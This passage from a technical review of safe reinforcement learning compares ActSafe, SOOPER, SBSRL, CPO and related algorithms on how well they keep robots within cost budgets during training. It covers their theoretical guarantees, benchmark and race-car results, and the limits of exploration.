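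In ActSafe's first phase, the reward for an episode is the sum of σ(s, a) over its steps. A 1,000-step trip over familiar ground, with σ = 0.01 throughout, totals 10. A trip of the same length with σ = 0.5 for 100 steps and 0.01 for the rest totals 59, so ActSafe selects it over the first if its worst-case cost is within the budget. As the data accumulate, σ shrinks, worst-case costs fall and more policies fit within the budget. ActSafe can work with large networks because it expands this set without having to list the safe policies.

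### What "near-optimal" refers to

For an idealised version of ActSafe, As and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every policy it runs is feasible. They also prove that, after a finite number of exploratory episodes, it can find a policy whose return is within ε of the best in a reachable set. This set contains the policies that H successive expansions could add to the initial safe set if the learner knew the environment to within a small error.

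ActSafe's final policy is therefore near-optimal among the policies it can reach from its starting point, but not necessarily among all feasible policies. As in SafeOpt, a better policy may be unreachable if the policies in between are unsafe. For instance, a robot may be able to pass an obstacle safely on either side, while every policy halfway between the two would drive it into the obstacle.

In the idealised version, each link in the chain is very short. A new policy π joins the safe set only if it is close to some policy π′ that is already there:

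P(π′) + D(π, π′) ≤ d.

D limits how much the cost could rise when the robot's commands change, and it grows with the square of the episode length. Suppose an episode has 1,000 steps, each step costs at most 1, the noise in the state is 0.1, and changing a command by one unit moves the next state by at most one unit. With 10 units of budget left, the two policies' commands can differ by only about a millionth of a unit at each step. The number of episodes in the theorem grows at least with the sixth power of the episode length, so doubling the length multiplies that number by at least 64.

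The practical version drops D and accepts any policy whose worst-case cost is within the budget. It also replaces the search for the worst model with a simpler penalty, added to the predicted cost wherever the model is uncertain. The proof would require a penalty of a particular size, but As and colleagues tune it as a hyperparameter.

### ActSafe's safety results

The experiments closest to the theory used Gaussian processes on two small simulated tasks, a pendulum and a cart with a pole attached. The pendulum had to stay below a speed limit and the cart had to stay near the centre of its track. ActSafe explored for ten episodes, then used the learned model to plan how to swing the pendulum or pole upright. As and colleagues compared it with a version that used only the model's average prediction and with OPAX, an algorithm that explores actively without a safety limit.

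ActSafe incurred no cost during exploration, while both alternatives did. On the pendulum, it covered the states inside the safety boundary well. However, its pessimism led to a lower final return than either alternative achieved.

The larger experiments used Safety Gym's Point robot on three tasks: reaching a goal, pressing a button and pushing a box. The robot's only observations were camera images. An ensemble of neural networks, all trained on the same data, replaced the Gaussian process, and the disagreement between their predictions measured the uncertainty. The policy had about 750,000 parameters. As and colleagues compared ActSafe with CPO, LAMBDA and BSRP-Lag, a more recent method that, like LAMBDA, learns a model and penalises cost. They ran each algorithm with ten random seeds and a budget of 25.

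ActSafe violated the limit much less than the others on all three tasks. Its returns were slightly lower than LAMBDA's, which As and colleagues attribute to the caution needed for safety. BSRP-Lag generally did worse than either algorithm on both safety and return. On Doggo, a four-legged robot, ActSafe again kept its costs within the limit and beat CPO on both measures, but its return was moderately lower than LAMBDA's. These costs exclude the first 200,000 steps, a warm-up period in which every algorithm could collect data without having to be safe.

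As and colleagues also tested ActSafe on a simulated humanoid that had to cross a field of poles without hitting them or falling. The humanoid started with a ready-made walking controller, so ActSafe only had to learn where to go. ActSafe hit far fewer poles and fell less often than OPAX, by a measure that combines the two, and made similar progress.

### SOOPER: a policy to fall back on

ActSafe's first phase ignores the task. Wendl and colleagues object that the robot spends this phase learning a policy it will never need, and that its performance can be arbitrarily poor until the phase ends. Their algorithm, SOOPER, optimizes for reward and information together. It relies on a cautious prior policy that is already known to be feasible and might come from a simulator or old data.

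Before each action, SOOPER adds up

cost so far + worst-case cost of taking the action and then following the prior policy.

If the total is below the budget, the robot takes the action. Otherwise, it switches to the prior policy for the rest of the episode. The table shows an invented example with a budget of 25 and no discounting.

| Step | Cost so far | Worst-case cost of the action, then the prior | Total | Decision |
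|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 12 | 10 | 22 | Take the action |
| 401 | 13 | 11 | 24 | Take the action |
| 402 | 13 | 14 | 27 | Switch to the prior |

The switch at step 402 comes in time because of the test at step 401. The total used in that test already assumed that the robot would follow the prior policy from step 402 onwards, and it was at most 24 on average. An action can pass the test only if switching immediately afterwards would keep the average total within the limit.

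The Lyapunov methods also compare each action with the future cost of a baseline policy, but they fix each state's slack in advance. SOOPER instead tracks the cost incurred so far, so a robot that has incurred less than expected can take a route that the prior policy would avoid. The guarantee still covers only the expected cost.

To predict the worst-case cost, SOOPER adds a penalty for model uncertainty at each step, much as ActSafe does. The penalty used in the proof is very large. Suppose γ = 0.99, the state has four variables, each step costs at most 1, the noise is 0.1, and the true next state is always within two σ of the prediction. An uncertainty of 0.001 would then add about 6 to the cost of a single step. When Wendl and colleagues varied the penalty on a cart-pole task, larger values kept the cost within the limit more consistently but earned less reward.

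### Learning to avoid the switch

SOOPER trains its policy on episodes simulated with the learned model. A simulated episode ends when the real robot would switch to the prior policy. The policy being trained receives a final reward equal to a pessimistic estimate of the total reward the prior policy would collect from there. If the prior policy would collect 5 and another route would yield 12 without triggering the switch, the trained policy learns to take the other route.

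This turns the CMDP into a problem with no explicit cost limit, because a policy that spends too much loses the chance to earn more than the prior. Standard deep reinforcement learning algorithms can then solve it. The objective for each simulated episode is the discounted sum of

reward + λσ(s, a).

The second term is an uncertainty bonus, and λ sets its size. Part of the bonus encourages the policy to look for higher rewards, and part encourages it to collect data that will allow longer episodes before the switch. The robot explores too little if λ is too small, and wastes episodes on places that don't matter for the task if λ is too large. Wendl and colleagues found that this waste matters less as training gets longer.

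A version of SOOPER without the simulated ending still incurred high costs on the cart-pole and a simulated race car, because training gave the policy no signal that it would trigger the switch. The full version switched less often as training went on.

### SOOPER's regret bound

Regret is the return lost by not running the best feasible policy from the start. If the best feasible policy earns 25 per episode and the first three policies earn 10, 15 and 20, the regret is 15 + 10 + 5 = 30. Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every policy that SOOPER runs is feasible and the regret after N episodes grows no faster than

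Γ^(7/2) × √N.

Γ measures how much the learner could still discover about the environment from the data. If Γ stays roughly constant, quadrupling the number of episodes doubles the regret, which halves the average loss per episode. The average loss approaches zero only if Γ grows more slowly than about the seventh root of N, which happens only in fairly smooth environments.

The proof divides the loss into two parts. One comes from planning with an imperfect model, and the other from switching to the prior policy when the best policy would have been safe. Both shrink as the model improves, because the worst-case costs get closer to the true ones.

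This result is stronger than ActSafe's because it limits the loss during training as well as at the end, and it compares SOOPER with the best feasible policy instead of the best reachable one. But it also assumes more about the prior policy, whose expected future cost from any state must be no higher than the best policy's.

### SOOPER in simulation and on a race car

Wendl and colleagues tested SOOPER on five simulated tasks. They trained a prior policy in a simulator with slightly wrong physics, such as a pole of the wrong length, then continued training with the correct physics. They compared SOOPER with SAILR, which also hands over to a backup policy, and with two methods that don't guarantee safety during learning, CRPO and a primal-dual method, starting all of them from the same prior policy. They measured the highest cost at any point in training, estimated each time from 128 episodes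 and averaged over five seeds.

SOOPER stayed within the limit on all five tasks, and its final return on each was at least as good as that of any other algorithm that did so. It also learned a cart-pole task from camera images, and a Safety Gym navigation task with a prior policy trained only on recorded data, without exceeding the limit. In another test, random disturbances of up to 0.25 changed the robots' commands, which ranged from −1 to 1. SOOPER remained safe, although the theory does not cover this kind of noise.

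They then trained a real remote-controlled race car, with the algorithm choosing a steering and throttle command 60 times a second. The car had to reach a goal behind three obstacles made of tyres. The cost assigned to a collision increased with speed, and leaving the arena also had a cost. Delays in the motors and the tracking cameras made the car hard to control. The prior policy came from a physics simulator.

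In five runs with different seeds, SOOPER ended with about twice the prior policy's reward and kept its cost within the limit throughout training. In a second experiment, the prior policy came from about ten minutes of recorded driving. SOOPER again improved on it and stayed within the limit.

This is much better evidence about learning in the real world than the Fetch robot's 500-metre drive, because the car's policy kept learning on the track. But the experiment used a small car on one course, and the published curves are averages over the five runs, which could hide a single run that went over the limit. Wendl and colleagues also did not train the car with any rival algorithm, so the experiment can't show whether a simpler method would have been just as safe.

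### SBSRL: one budget, many models

*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) criticizes ActSafe and SOOPER because penalties for uncertainty can make the robot more cautious than necessary and exploration bonuses need careful tuning. Its algorithm, SBSRL, replaces the penalties and bonuses with constraints.

For safety, it draws M random models of the environment, all consistent with what the learner knows, and requires the policy to stay within the budget on every one:

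J_c(π, fₘ) ≤ d − Δ for m = 1, …, M.

Here fₘ is one of the models, and Δ is a small safety margin. Suppose the budget is 25, the margin is 1, and five models predict costs of 14, 17, 19, 21 and 28 for some policy. The average is 19.8, but SBSRL rejects the policy because one prediction is above 24. As new data arrive, SBSRL corrects any part of a model that has become implausible. If the fifth model's prediction falls to 23 as a result, SBSRL allows the policy.

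To ensure exploration, SBSRL requires the expected total uncertainty encountered in an episode under the policy to reach a threshold. It maximises the predicted reward subject to this constraint and the safety constraints. If the most rewarding safe policy already meets the threshold, the exploration constraint has no effect. If no safe policy can reach it, there is little left to learn, so SBSRL stops exploring and returns the safe policy with the highest predicted reward.

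Vignola and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every policy is feasible and exploration ends after a finite number of episodes. The final policy is then within ε of the best policy that can be reached from the initial safe set along a continuous path of policies, each feasible with some margin. ActSafe has the same kind of near-optimality guarantee, and neither guarantee covers good policies on the far side of an unsafe region.

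The safety proof needs at least one of the random models to be very close to the true environment everywhere, which takes many models. Let B measure how far the environment can differ from the learner's initial guess. With four state variables, B = 2 and a 5% chance of failure, the formula gives at least 8,900 models, before accounting for how close the best one has to be. Vignola and colleagues call this a conservative worst case and used far fewer in practice: 30 with Gaussian processes and five with neural networks.

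### SBSRL's safety results

With Gaussian processes, SBSRL stayed within the limit in every episode on the pendulum and cart-pole tasks, over five seeds, and its final returns were close to the best possible. A version that applied the budget only to the average prediction broke the limit on both tasks. The proof doesn't cover the quick sampling method used in the main experiments, which redraws the model's errors at every step. A repeat of the test with the method from the proof also had no violations.

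Vignola and colleagues state that the theorems do not apply to the neural-network version. They compared this version with SOOPER and with MBPO, a standard model-based algorithm with no pessimism about cost, on five simulated tasks. They prepared five starting models from recorded data and ran online training five times from each, for 25 runs per task. They report that SBSRL stayed safe throughout training and earned more reward than the safe alternatives, while MBPO exceeded the limit on some tasks. On the cart-pole, using more than five networks increased the safety margin but slightly reduced the return.

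They also trained a real race car under the same conditions as Wendl and colleagues, at 60 commands a second. SBSRL started with 25,000 recorded steps from a safe but mediocre policy, then learned on the track for 75 episodes. The cost limit allowed light contact with the tyres but not a serious crash. Over three seeds, SBSRL improved on the starting policy's reward and stayed within the limit. A version that used only the average cost prediction had higher costs during training.

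The comparison supports checking every model instead of the average, but three runs are few, and SOOPER was not part of the hardware test. SBSRL also still needs tuning. The exploration threshold in the theory is hard to calculate, so Vignola and colleagues chose it by experiment. They found that the results were not very sensitive to it, but a threshold much too high ended exploration early, and a very low one slowed learning. In theory, a poor choice affects only the reward, because the safety constraints still apply.

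### An interior-point planner inside ActSafe

Active exploration and restricted updates are compatible. ActSafe has to find a policy that maximises uncertainty or reward while keeping its worst-case cost within the budget. For image-based tasks, it does this with LB-SGD, an interior-point method that uses a log barrier and safe step sizes. Yarden As and Andreas Krause, the main critics of interior-point methods, co-wrote LB-SGD as well as ActSafe, SOOPER and SBSRL.

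Here, LB-SGD updates the policy inside the learned model rather than directly on a robot. An infeasible policy does no damage there, and the robot runs only the final policy. The barrier is meant to ensure that this final policy meets the pessimistic cost limit. As in the earlier experiments with LAMBDA, LB-SGD's own guarantee does not strictly apply, because a learned model can be biased.

When As and colleagues replaced LB-SGD with the penalty method from LAMBDA and left the rest of ActSafe unchanged, the new version broke the limit during training, even though it had the same warm-up data. The version with LB-SGD stayed within the limit but had a slightly lower return.

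In another test, they trained Point for 300,000 steps in one simulated environment, then changed its motor strength or the floor's friction. Without LB-SGD and pessimism, ActSafe did not always stay within the limit after the change. Pessimism kept it safe but sometimes reduced its reward.

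## Do restricted updates keep training safe in practice?

In 2017, Achiam and colleagues claimed that CPO nearly satisfies the cost limit at every iteration. The ActSafe paper, by As and colleagues, lists CPO among the methods that do not ensure safety during learning. Both can be right, because they use different standards. ActSafe requires every policy it runs to be feasible with high probability. Achiam and colleagues promise only that each policy will come close to meeting the limit, and their worst-case bound allows such large violations that it rules nothing out.

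That part of the dispute is about definitions, so experiments can't resolve it, but they can show how often CPO's policies exceed the budget and by how much.

The answer depends on what the experimenter measures. Most papers report the cost at the end of training, but a run that finishes at 24 with a budget of 25 may have produced hundreds of infeasible policies on the way. Cost regret, the sum of all violations during training, includes these policies but does not separate frequency from severity. For example, 100 policies that are each 5 over the budget have the same cost regret as 10 that are each 50 over.

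### Safety Gym reverses the 2017 result

Ray and colleagues ran the first broad comparison in 2019, when they released Safety Gym. They tested CPO against primal-dual versions of PPO and TRPO. CPO had kept to the limits better than a primal-dual method in the 2017 experiments, but on Safety Gym its cost stayed above the limit on nearly every task, while the primal-dual methods mostly brought the cost down to the limit.

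Ray and colleagues blamed approximation errors in CPO's updates and inferred that their tasks were harder than the earlier ones. One difference is that Safety Gym rearranges its hazards every episode, whereas the boundaries in the 2017 Circle task never move. The result is especially credible because Joshua Achiam, who led the CPO paper, also co-wrote the 2019 study.

### A shared benchmark, but few neutral testers

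Safety-Gymnasium, which Ji and colleagues released in 2023, is now the usual test. In its running tasks, each step above a speed limit counts as one safety violation. In the Goal tasks, the robot has to avoid eight hazards. In the Button tasks, it must press the right one of four buttons without touching the others or two moving obstacles. The same group's OmniSafe library provides ready-made versions of CPO, IPO and many other algorithms.

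This makes results easier to compare, but the recent comparisons all come from researchers testing their own new algorithms, who have an interest in how those algorithms rank. They have much less interest in whether CPO beats IPO, so their results for the older methods are more trustworthy, although they may not have tuned those methods as carefully as their own.

Belouadah and colleagues trained 12 algorithms on nine tasks for 10 million steps, with five seeds each. The table shows the average cost over the last 100 of 500 epochs on seven of those tasks. The cost budget was 25. CSPO is their own algorithm.

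| Task | CPO | Primal-dual PPO | IPO | CSPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 19.6 | 24.3 | 26.6 | 24.5 |
| Humanoid | 18.3 | 25.5 | 30.4 | 18.0 |
| Hopper | 28.1 | 22.6 | 27.1 | 7.1 |
| PointGoal | 26.9 | 22.0 | 27.5 | 23.7 |
| PointButton | 25.0 | 24.1 | 28.6 | 24.4 |
| CarGoal | 27.4 | 26.8 | 27.1 | 24.0 |
| CarButton | 33.3 | 25.8 | 34.7 | 23.4 |

CPO finished over the budget on four of these tasks, by 8% to 12% on three of them and by a third on CarButton. The primal-dual method had a lower cost than CPO on all four navigation tasks, in line with the 2019 result.

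### Violations before the end

CSPO is a primal-dual method that reacts faster to violations. Ordinary primal-dual methods respond to the size of a violation without accounting for how steeply the cost changes with the policy's weights. CSPO estimates how far the weights must move to get back within the budget by dividing the size of the violation by this steepness. If the policy is 5 over the budget, the distance is 0.5 at a steepness of 10 and 2.5 at a steepness of 2.

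To turn this into a correction, CSPO adds a term to the usual penalty weight:

extra weight = α × violation / steepness².

With α = 0.3, the extra weight in this example is 0.015 on the steep slope and 0.375 on the gentle one. CSPO therefore corrects the policy strongly where the cost responds slowly and lightly where a strong correction would overshoot. The extra weight is zero whenever the policy is feasible, so CSPO shortens violations but isn't designed to prevent them.

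Belouadah and colleagues also counted the epochs in which the average cost was over the limit. On Ant, CSPO and primal-dual PPO both finished within the limit, but each had exceeded it in about 122 epochs, nearly a quarter of the run. On CarButton, primal-dual PPO exceeded it in 214 epochs and CSPO in 116.

CSPO recovered faster on PointGoal, taking an average of 3.1 epochs to get back within the limit, compared with 7.1 for primal-dual PPO and 21.5 for FOCOPS. Each epoch has 20,000 steps, or 20 full episodes, so even CSPO ran about 60 episodes over the limit each time. That would probably not count as safe training in a factory. The published counts do not include CPO or IPO.

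The best evidence of CPO's safety throughout training is the cost regret that Milosevic and colleagues measured in the C-TRPO study. Cost regret adds up the amounts by which successive policies exceed the cost budget, counting feasible policies as zero. If each policy ran for 20,000 steps, as in the CSPO experiments, training produced 500 policies, and CPO's average excess per policy was 0.2 on Humanoid, 5 on PointGoal and 12 on CarButton. The CarButton excess is half the budget, which is hard to describe as nearly satisfying the constraint.

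In the same study, final cost was a poor guide to safety during training. A primal-dual version of TRPO finished within the limit on average but had much more regret than the other methods that did so, because its cost kept swinging across the limit. P3O, which uses a fixed penalty, had very low regret but gave up reward by staying far below the limit.

It may be unfair to count all of this regret against CPO. Its guarantee assumes that the current policy is feasible, but benchmarks usually start from an untrained network, and Milosevic and colleagues acknowledge that in some tasks the first policy is already unsafe. Regret from such a start includes harm that no restriction on updates could have prevented.

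### Shorter training runs

A benchmark that stops training earlier gives a rough idea of what results from longer runs don't show. *SGPC* (Liu, Zhang and Cong, 2026) trained CPO for 1 million steps on four running tasks, and for 3 million on Humanoid and three navigation tasks. It then tested five trained policies per task for 100 episodes each. CPO's average cost exceeded the limit of 25 on six of the eight tasks.

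| Task | CPO's cost after 1 or 3 million steps | CPO's cost after 10 million steps (CSPO study) |
|---|---|---|
| Ant | 35.2 | 19.6 |
| Hopper | 61.1 | 28.1 |
| Humanoid | 1.7 | 18.3 |
| PointGoal | 19.4 | 26.9 |
| CarGoal | 29.6 | 27.4 |

The two studies used somewhat different settings, so the columns don't show the same training run at two stages. Still, on Ant and Hopper, CPO looks much less safe early in training than at the end. On PointGoal, its early cost was low, but its return was only 7.1, compared with 22.6 in the longer study, so the robot was reaching few goals.

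Liu and colleagues caution that CPO may need more steps than their own method to converge. This is a fair defence of CPO's final policy, but it does not help someone who needs every policy to be safe, since the robot also has to run the policies from early in training.

Their method, SGPC, is an addition to primal-dual algorithms that reuse old data. When the policy network proposes an action during training, SGPC tries a small set of random changes to it and scores each one:

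score = 0.1 × size of the change + predicted cost above the limit.

Suppose the predicted cost of the proposed action is 30 and the limit is 25. Leaving the action alone scores 5, where lower is better. A change of size 0.1 that lowers the predicted cost to 26 scores 1.01, so SGPC trains the network towards the changed action. The robot still carries out the network's original action, so SGPC doesn't directly block any action.

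The pull towards safer actions has its own weight, which grows as long as SGPC keeps finding improvements. Unlike an ordinary penalty weight, this weight does not shrink when the policy becomes feasible.

The two versions of SGPC finished below the limit on all eight tasks, with costs between 0 and 15.6. They also stayed below tighter limits of 5 and 15 on the four tasks where Liu and colleagues tested those limits. An ordinary primal-dual algorithm, TD3-Lag, reached a cost of 390 on Hopper with a limit of 5. All these costs were measured after training, so they don't show how many unsafe policies SGPC ran during training.

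### Too few episodes to see the limit

CPO must estimate the current policy's cost before it can restrict the next policy, and a single batch of data gives a poor estimate. In the SGPC study, the cost of CPO's policies on PointGoal varied between episodes with a standard deviation of about 41, partly because the five policies differed. An average over 20 episodes, the number in one epoch of the CSPO study, would have a standard error of about 9. A policy whose true cost is 25 would often appear to cost as little as 16 or as much as 34.

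Reducing the standard error to 1 would take about 1,700 episodes for one policy, or 1.7 million steps, which is a sixth of the training run.

Noise matters more because CPO's updates are often designed to land exactly on the limit. If the errors are equally likely in either direction, about half of those policies will exceed it. This may be why CPO's final costs in the CSPO study cluster around 25 on several tasks. SGPC's costs on the navigation tasks were between 8.8 and 14.4, which leaves room for error.

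Milosevic and colleagues write that CPO guarantees constraint satisfaction with unlimited data. The 2017 theorem is weaker, because it allows for errors in the surrogate even when the measurements are perfect.

### Straight lines on a curved surface

CPO's linear approximation of the cost adds another error of at most ½Mz² for a step of length z, the same error LB-SGD allows for when choosing a safe step size. With a slope of 20 and M = 100, a step of 0.1 gives a predicted rise of 2 and an error of up to 0.5. Doubling the step doubles the predicted rise to 4 but quadruples the possible error to 2.

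CPO's line search catches some of these errors, but it uses the same batch of data and the same learned cost estimates, so it can't correct mistakes in either.

### Cost estimates that run too low

Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025) argue in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* that learned cost estimates are usually too low, because the learner seeks actions with a low predicted cost and so favours those whose cost it has underestimated. This bias makes noise more harmful than it would be if the errors were as often too high as too low.

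Suppose two actions both have a true cost of 10, and each estimate is independently equally likely to be 8 or 12. The lower estimate is 12 only if both are 12, which happens a quarter of the time, so it averages 9 even though both actions cost 10. With four actions, the lowest estimate averages 8.25.

CPO has a similar effect without comparing a list of actions, because an update that reduces the predicted cost moves the policy towards actions whose cost is underestimated. The network is then trained on its own predictions for later states, which spreads the error to earlier ones.

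Gao and colleagues compared the costs predicted by CPO and a primal-dual method with the average cost of 1,000 actual episodes. Both methods consistently underestimated the cost in several environments. These errors do harm when they are larger in dangerous states than in harmless ones, because a risky route then looks almost as safe as a cautious one. An equal error in every state would not change which actions an update prefers.

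### MICE: remembering unsafe states

Gao and colleagues' algorithm, MICE, tries to correct these estimates with a memory of states in which the robot recently incurred a cost. For each new state, MICE finds the ten most similar states in the memory and calculates an intrinsic cost:

intrinsic cost = √( Σ 0.001 / (distance² + 0.001) ).

The sum runs over the ten remembered states. If the new state is identical to all ten, the intrinsic cost is about 3.2. At a distance of 0.1 from each of them it is about 0.95, and at a distance of 1 it is 0.1. (MICE then rescales these values.) When the cost network learns, its target for each step is

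actual cost + β × intrinsic cost + γ × predicted cost from the next state.

The predicted cost is therefore higher when a robot is heading back to a place where it hit something. MICE raises β when the network's predictions are below the observed costs and lowers it when they are above. It also multiplies β by γⁿ at the n-th update, so the extra cost fades as training continues. The proof that the estimates converge to the true costs relies on this fading and applies only to problems small enough to store every estimate in a table.

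MICE can replace the cost estimates in CPO or a primal-dual method. Gao and colleagues tested both versions on four navigation and four running tasks, for 10 million steps with six seeds. On the running tasks, the average cost stayed within the limit throughout training, and MICE was as safe as Sauté and Simmer, two methods designed for zero violations, while getting more reward. On the navigation tasks, it also reduced violations, and its returns were similar to or better than those of most alternatives. On CarGoal, CPO got more reward than its MICE version but exceeded the limit.

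MICE also improved the cost estimates, bringing the gap between predicted and actual costs close to zero. A simpler correction, which trains two cost networks and uses the higher prediction, reduced the gap but did not close it.

MICE may work just by making the robot more cautious everywhere. To test this, Gao and colleagues replaced the intrinsic cost with fixed amounts of 3, 5 and 15. Returns fell, and 5 led to more violations than 3. This suggests that it matters where the extra cost is applied. Running plain CPO with a lower budget, the simplest way to add caution, would be a useful further test.

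The theoretical gain is small. MICE lowers CPO's worst-case limit on the next policy's cost by the expected total of the intrinsic costs. Before this reduction, the limit allows an excess of roughly 1,400 with the earlier example's settings. MICE also has to visit an unsafe state before it can store it in memory. Gao and colleagues suggest filling the memory from existing data in fields such as driving, where collecting unsafe examples is too expensive.

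### The methods that are missing

None of these comparisons includes Chow and colleagues' Lyapunov methods, so the evidence that those methods keep training safe comes almost entirely from their inventors' own experiments, which used easier tasks and looser budgets. CPO's results don't show that a Lyapunov method would fail in the same way, because it restricts the policy differently, with a rule for each state. But there is also no reason to assume that a Lyapunov method would do better with learned cost estimates, which are likely to be too low for the same reason as CPO's.

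The four studies test log barriers only in the form of IPO. In the CSPO study, IPO finished over the limit on eight of nine tasks. This is weak evidence against log barriers in general. IPO needs a feasible starting policy, and Belouadah and colleagues used a single penalty setting for every task, although IPO's inventors recommended searching for the right one. IPO also has no safe step size. LB-SGD, the interior-point method with the strongest guarantee, does have one, but none of the four studies includes it, so it has not been tested on the standard benchmark.

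### A test that would settle the question

A fair test would start every algorithm from the same policy, after confirming that the policy's cost is well within the budget. This would remove violations caused by an unsafe start and give CPO, the Lyapunov methods and LB-SGD the conditions their proofs assume.

The main measurement should be the true cost of the policies run during training. In a simulator, the experimenter can pause training and run each policy for 1,000 extra episodes that aren't used for training. With a standard deviation of 41 per episode, this gives a standard error of about 1.3. Checking every tenth policy in a 500-epoch run would take 50 million steps, five times as many as the training itself, which is practical in simulation. The experimenter should report the share of infeasible policies and the largest excess over the cost limit separately for each seed, because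 a bad run may not be visible in an average.

CarButton, CarGoal and PointGoal are the most useful tasks, because contact with obstacles is hard to predict and CPO exceeded the limit on all three even after 10 million steps. Ant would be an easier comparison. Each algorithm should also run with a target of 20 instead of 25, to show whether a simple safety margin works as well as a more complicated method. The experimenters should have no algorithm of their own in the test and should fix all settings in advance, since any tuning run on a real robot could do harm.

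Achiam and colleagues' claim that CPO nearly satisfies its constraints would be well supported if its policies stayed below about 27 or 28 in every run. If many of them reached 35 or 40 from a safe start, the claim would be false even by its loose standard.

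## Does ordinary training gather enough data?

A learner can stay within its budget throughout training and still learn a poor policy because it never collected the data it needed to find a better one. Wendl and colleagues raise this objection against trust-region, Lyapunov and interior-point methods.

The objection covers two separate problems. The first, which can stop any reinforcement learner, is that the learner may never receive a reward for the behaviour it needs, so no signal moves its policy in the right direction. The second arises only under a safety limit, when the data indicate that a policy would earn a high reward but are not enough to show that it is feasible. The published experiments provide much less evidence about the second problem.

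### A reward that random actions almost never find

Imagine a robot in a corridor with 20 junctions. At each one it turns left or right, and only one direction leads onward. A wrong turn takes it into an empty room, where it waits for the episode to end. The robot receives a reward of 1 if it passes all 20 junctions and 0 otherwise. An untrained policy that picks each turn at random succeeds once in 2²⁰ episodes, or about once in a million.

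Suppose the algorithm collects 1,000 episodes for each update. In about 999 of every 1,000 updates, every episode in the batch has a return of zero. The policy gradient weights each action by the return minus the baseline, and both are zero, so the estimated gradient is zero and the policy does not change. On average, the robot needs over a million episodes to succeed for the first time.

Later progress is much faster. If training raises the chance of each correct turn to 60%, the robot succeeds about once in 27,000 episodes, and at 90% it succeeds about once in eight.

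Even perfect measurements of the gradient would help little at the start, because the true gradient is tiny. If the policy has one weight per junction, the slope for each weight is only about one two-millionth.

All of this can happen without a safety limit, though a limit could make it worse. With no reward signal, nothing in CPO's objective favours changing a feasible policy. The gradient of a log-barrier objective, by contrast, still contains its cost term, which pushes the policy towards lower cost however large the margin is. If moving carries any risk of a collision, the lowest-cost policy is to stand still, and a robot that stands still never passes a junction. This is an inference from the formula, not an experimental result.

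### A good policy that the learner cannot show to be safe

Now suppose that the budget is 1 and the learner can choose between three policies. It knows what each would earn.

| Policy | Reward per episode | What the learner knows about its cost |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | Within the budget |
| B | 0 | Within the budget |
| C | 10 | Between 0.2 and 1.8 (the true cost is 0.6) |

Only runs of B provide information about C. For instance, B might drive along the edge of an area that C crosses. Suppose three runs of B narrow the range for C to between 0.2 and 1.0.

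A pessimistic learner has to assume that C costs 1.8, so it can't run C. A gives more reward than B, so a learner that only seeks reward always runs A, which provides no information about C. A learner that runs B three times gives up a total reward of 3, but afterwards it gets 9 more per episode than A would give. Over 100 episodes its total reward is 970, compared with 100 for the learner that stays with A.

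Optimism about reward doesn't help here, because the rewards of A and B are already known and the learner isn't allowed to run C, however high C's estimated reward is. According to As and colleagues, the same is true of Thompson sampling, which chooses actions using one model drawn at random from those that fit the data.

Active exploration also has a limit, because it depends on some assumption of continuity. B. Yang, Zheng and Li (2026), in *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*, study the set of states and actions from which a robot can stay safe under every model that it considers possible. They prove that once this set is as large as the current model allows, it can grow only if data from inside it improve predictions outside it, which requires such an assumption. Suppose a robot's stopping point can shift by at most 2 cm for each extra 1 cm/s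 of speed. If the robot stops at the 30 cm mark when driving at 10 cm/s, then at 11 cm/s it will stop no further than the 32 cm mark. Without the assumption, even a thousand trials at 10 cm/s would not help predict where the robot stops at 11 cm/s.

Policies in most deep reinforcement learning are partly random, so the claim that a reward-seeking learner stays with A forever is also too strong. If random variation produces something as informative as B in 1% of episodes, the learner gets its three useful runs after about 300 episodes. It loses roughly 2,700 in reward through the delay, but it does find C. If such behaviour occurs only once in a million episodes, the learner is in practice stuck with A.

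Finally, a learner can avoid getting stuck by requiring less proof that C is safe. If it used the middle of the range as its estimate, it would put C's cost at 1.0 and could run it immediately. That would be fine here, but if C truly cost 1.5, the robot would exceed its budget by half. CPO is closer to this kind of learner because it limits its best estimate of the cost rather than the worst case. The lack of proof is therefore mainly a problem for more cautious methods such as LB-SGD, and for ActSafe if it skipped its exploration phase.

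### What decides which data each family collects

The published algorithms show that the standard versions of all three families explore only through the policy's randomness, and that their objectives don't reward gathering information. How much further each mechanism narrows exploration is mostly inference.

CPO's trust region keeps each new batch of data close to the last one. *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* (Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta, 2020) describes CPO as a practical form of conservative exploration, in which a learner must never do much worse than a baseline policy. CPO's baseline is its current policy, which changes with every update, so the trust region doesn't permanently limit how far the policy can move. But CPO can reach a distant policy only through a series of small changes that each look worthwhile, and no small change looks worthwhile in the corridor.

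The trust region also slows the loss of randomness, but only weakly. With δ = 0.01 and a single motor command drawn from a bell curve, one update can narrow the curve by about 10%, and thirty such updates would leave it at a twentieth of its original width.

Lyapunov methods restrict exploration more directly. In the earlier example, a slack of 0.1 let the robot take a costly action 10% of the time. If a new route needs five such actions in a row, the robot completes it about once in 100,000 attempts. The learner rebuilds the rule around each new baseline, so the odds can improve, but only if the baseline moves in a helpful direction.

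The action-projection layer also reduces random variation towards danger. In the earlier steering example, it reduced a command of 0.5 to 0.05. Safety filters correct actions before the robot carries them out, and As and colleagues warn that these filters can lead to "arbitrarily bad exploration". Chow and colleagues' layer does a similar job, so the warning probably applies to it, although As and colleagues did not test it. Efroni and colleagues noted in 2020 that nobody had analysed how much reward Lyapunov methods lose while they learn.

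LB-SGD repeats the same policy most near the limit, where unexplored territory begins. The extra episodes that Ni and Kamgarpour require there make the estimates for that policy more precise but provide no data on new ones.

Ni and Kamgarpour's version also stops when the estimated gradient of the log-barrier objective falls below 1/(2t). At t = 20 the threshold is 0.025, while the whole reward gradient in the corridor is about 0.000002. If the turns don't affect cost, the algorithm would stop at its first update and return the untrained policy.

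### The assumption of coverage

Ni and Kamgarpour nevertheless prove that their algorithm gets close to the best feasible policy. The two results are compatible because their proof assumes, in effect, that the learner's data already cover the situations that matter.

The same assumption runs through the theory of policy gradients without safety limits. Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*, measure coverage with a mismatch coefficient:

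D is the largest ratio, over all states s, of the share of time the best policy spends in s to the chance that an episode starts in s.

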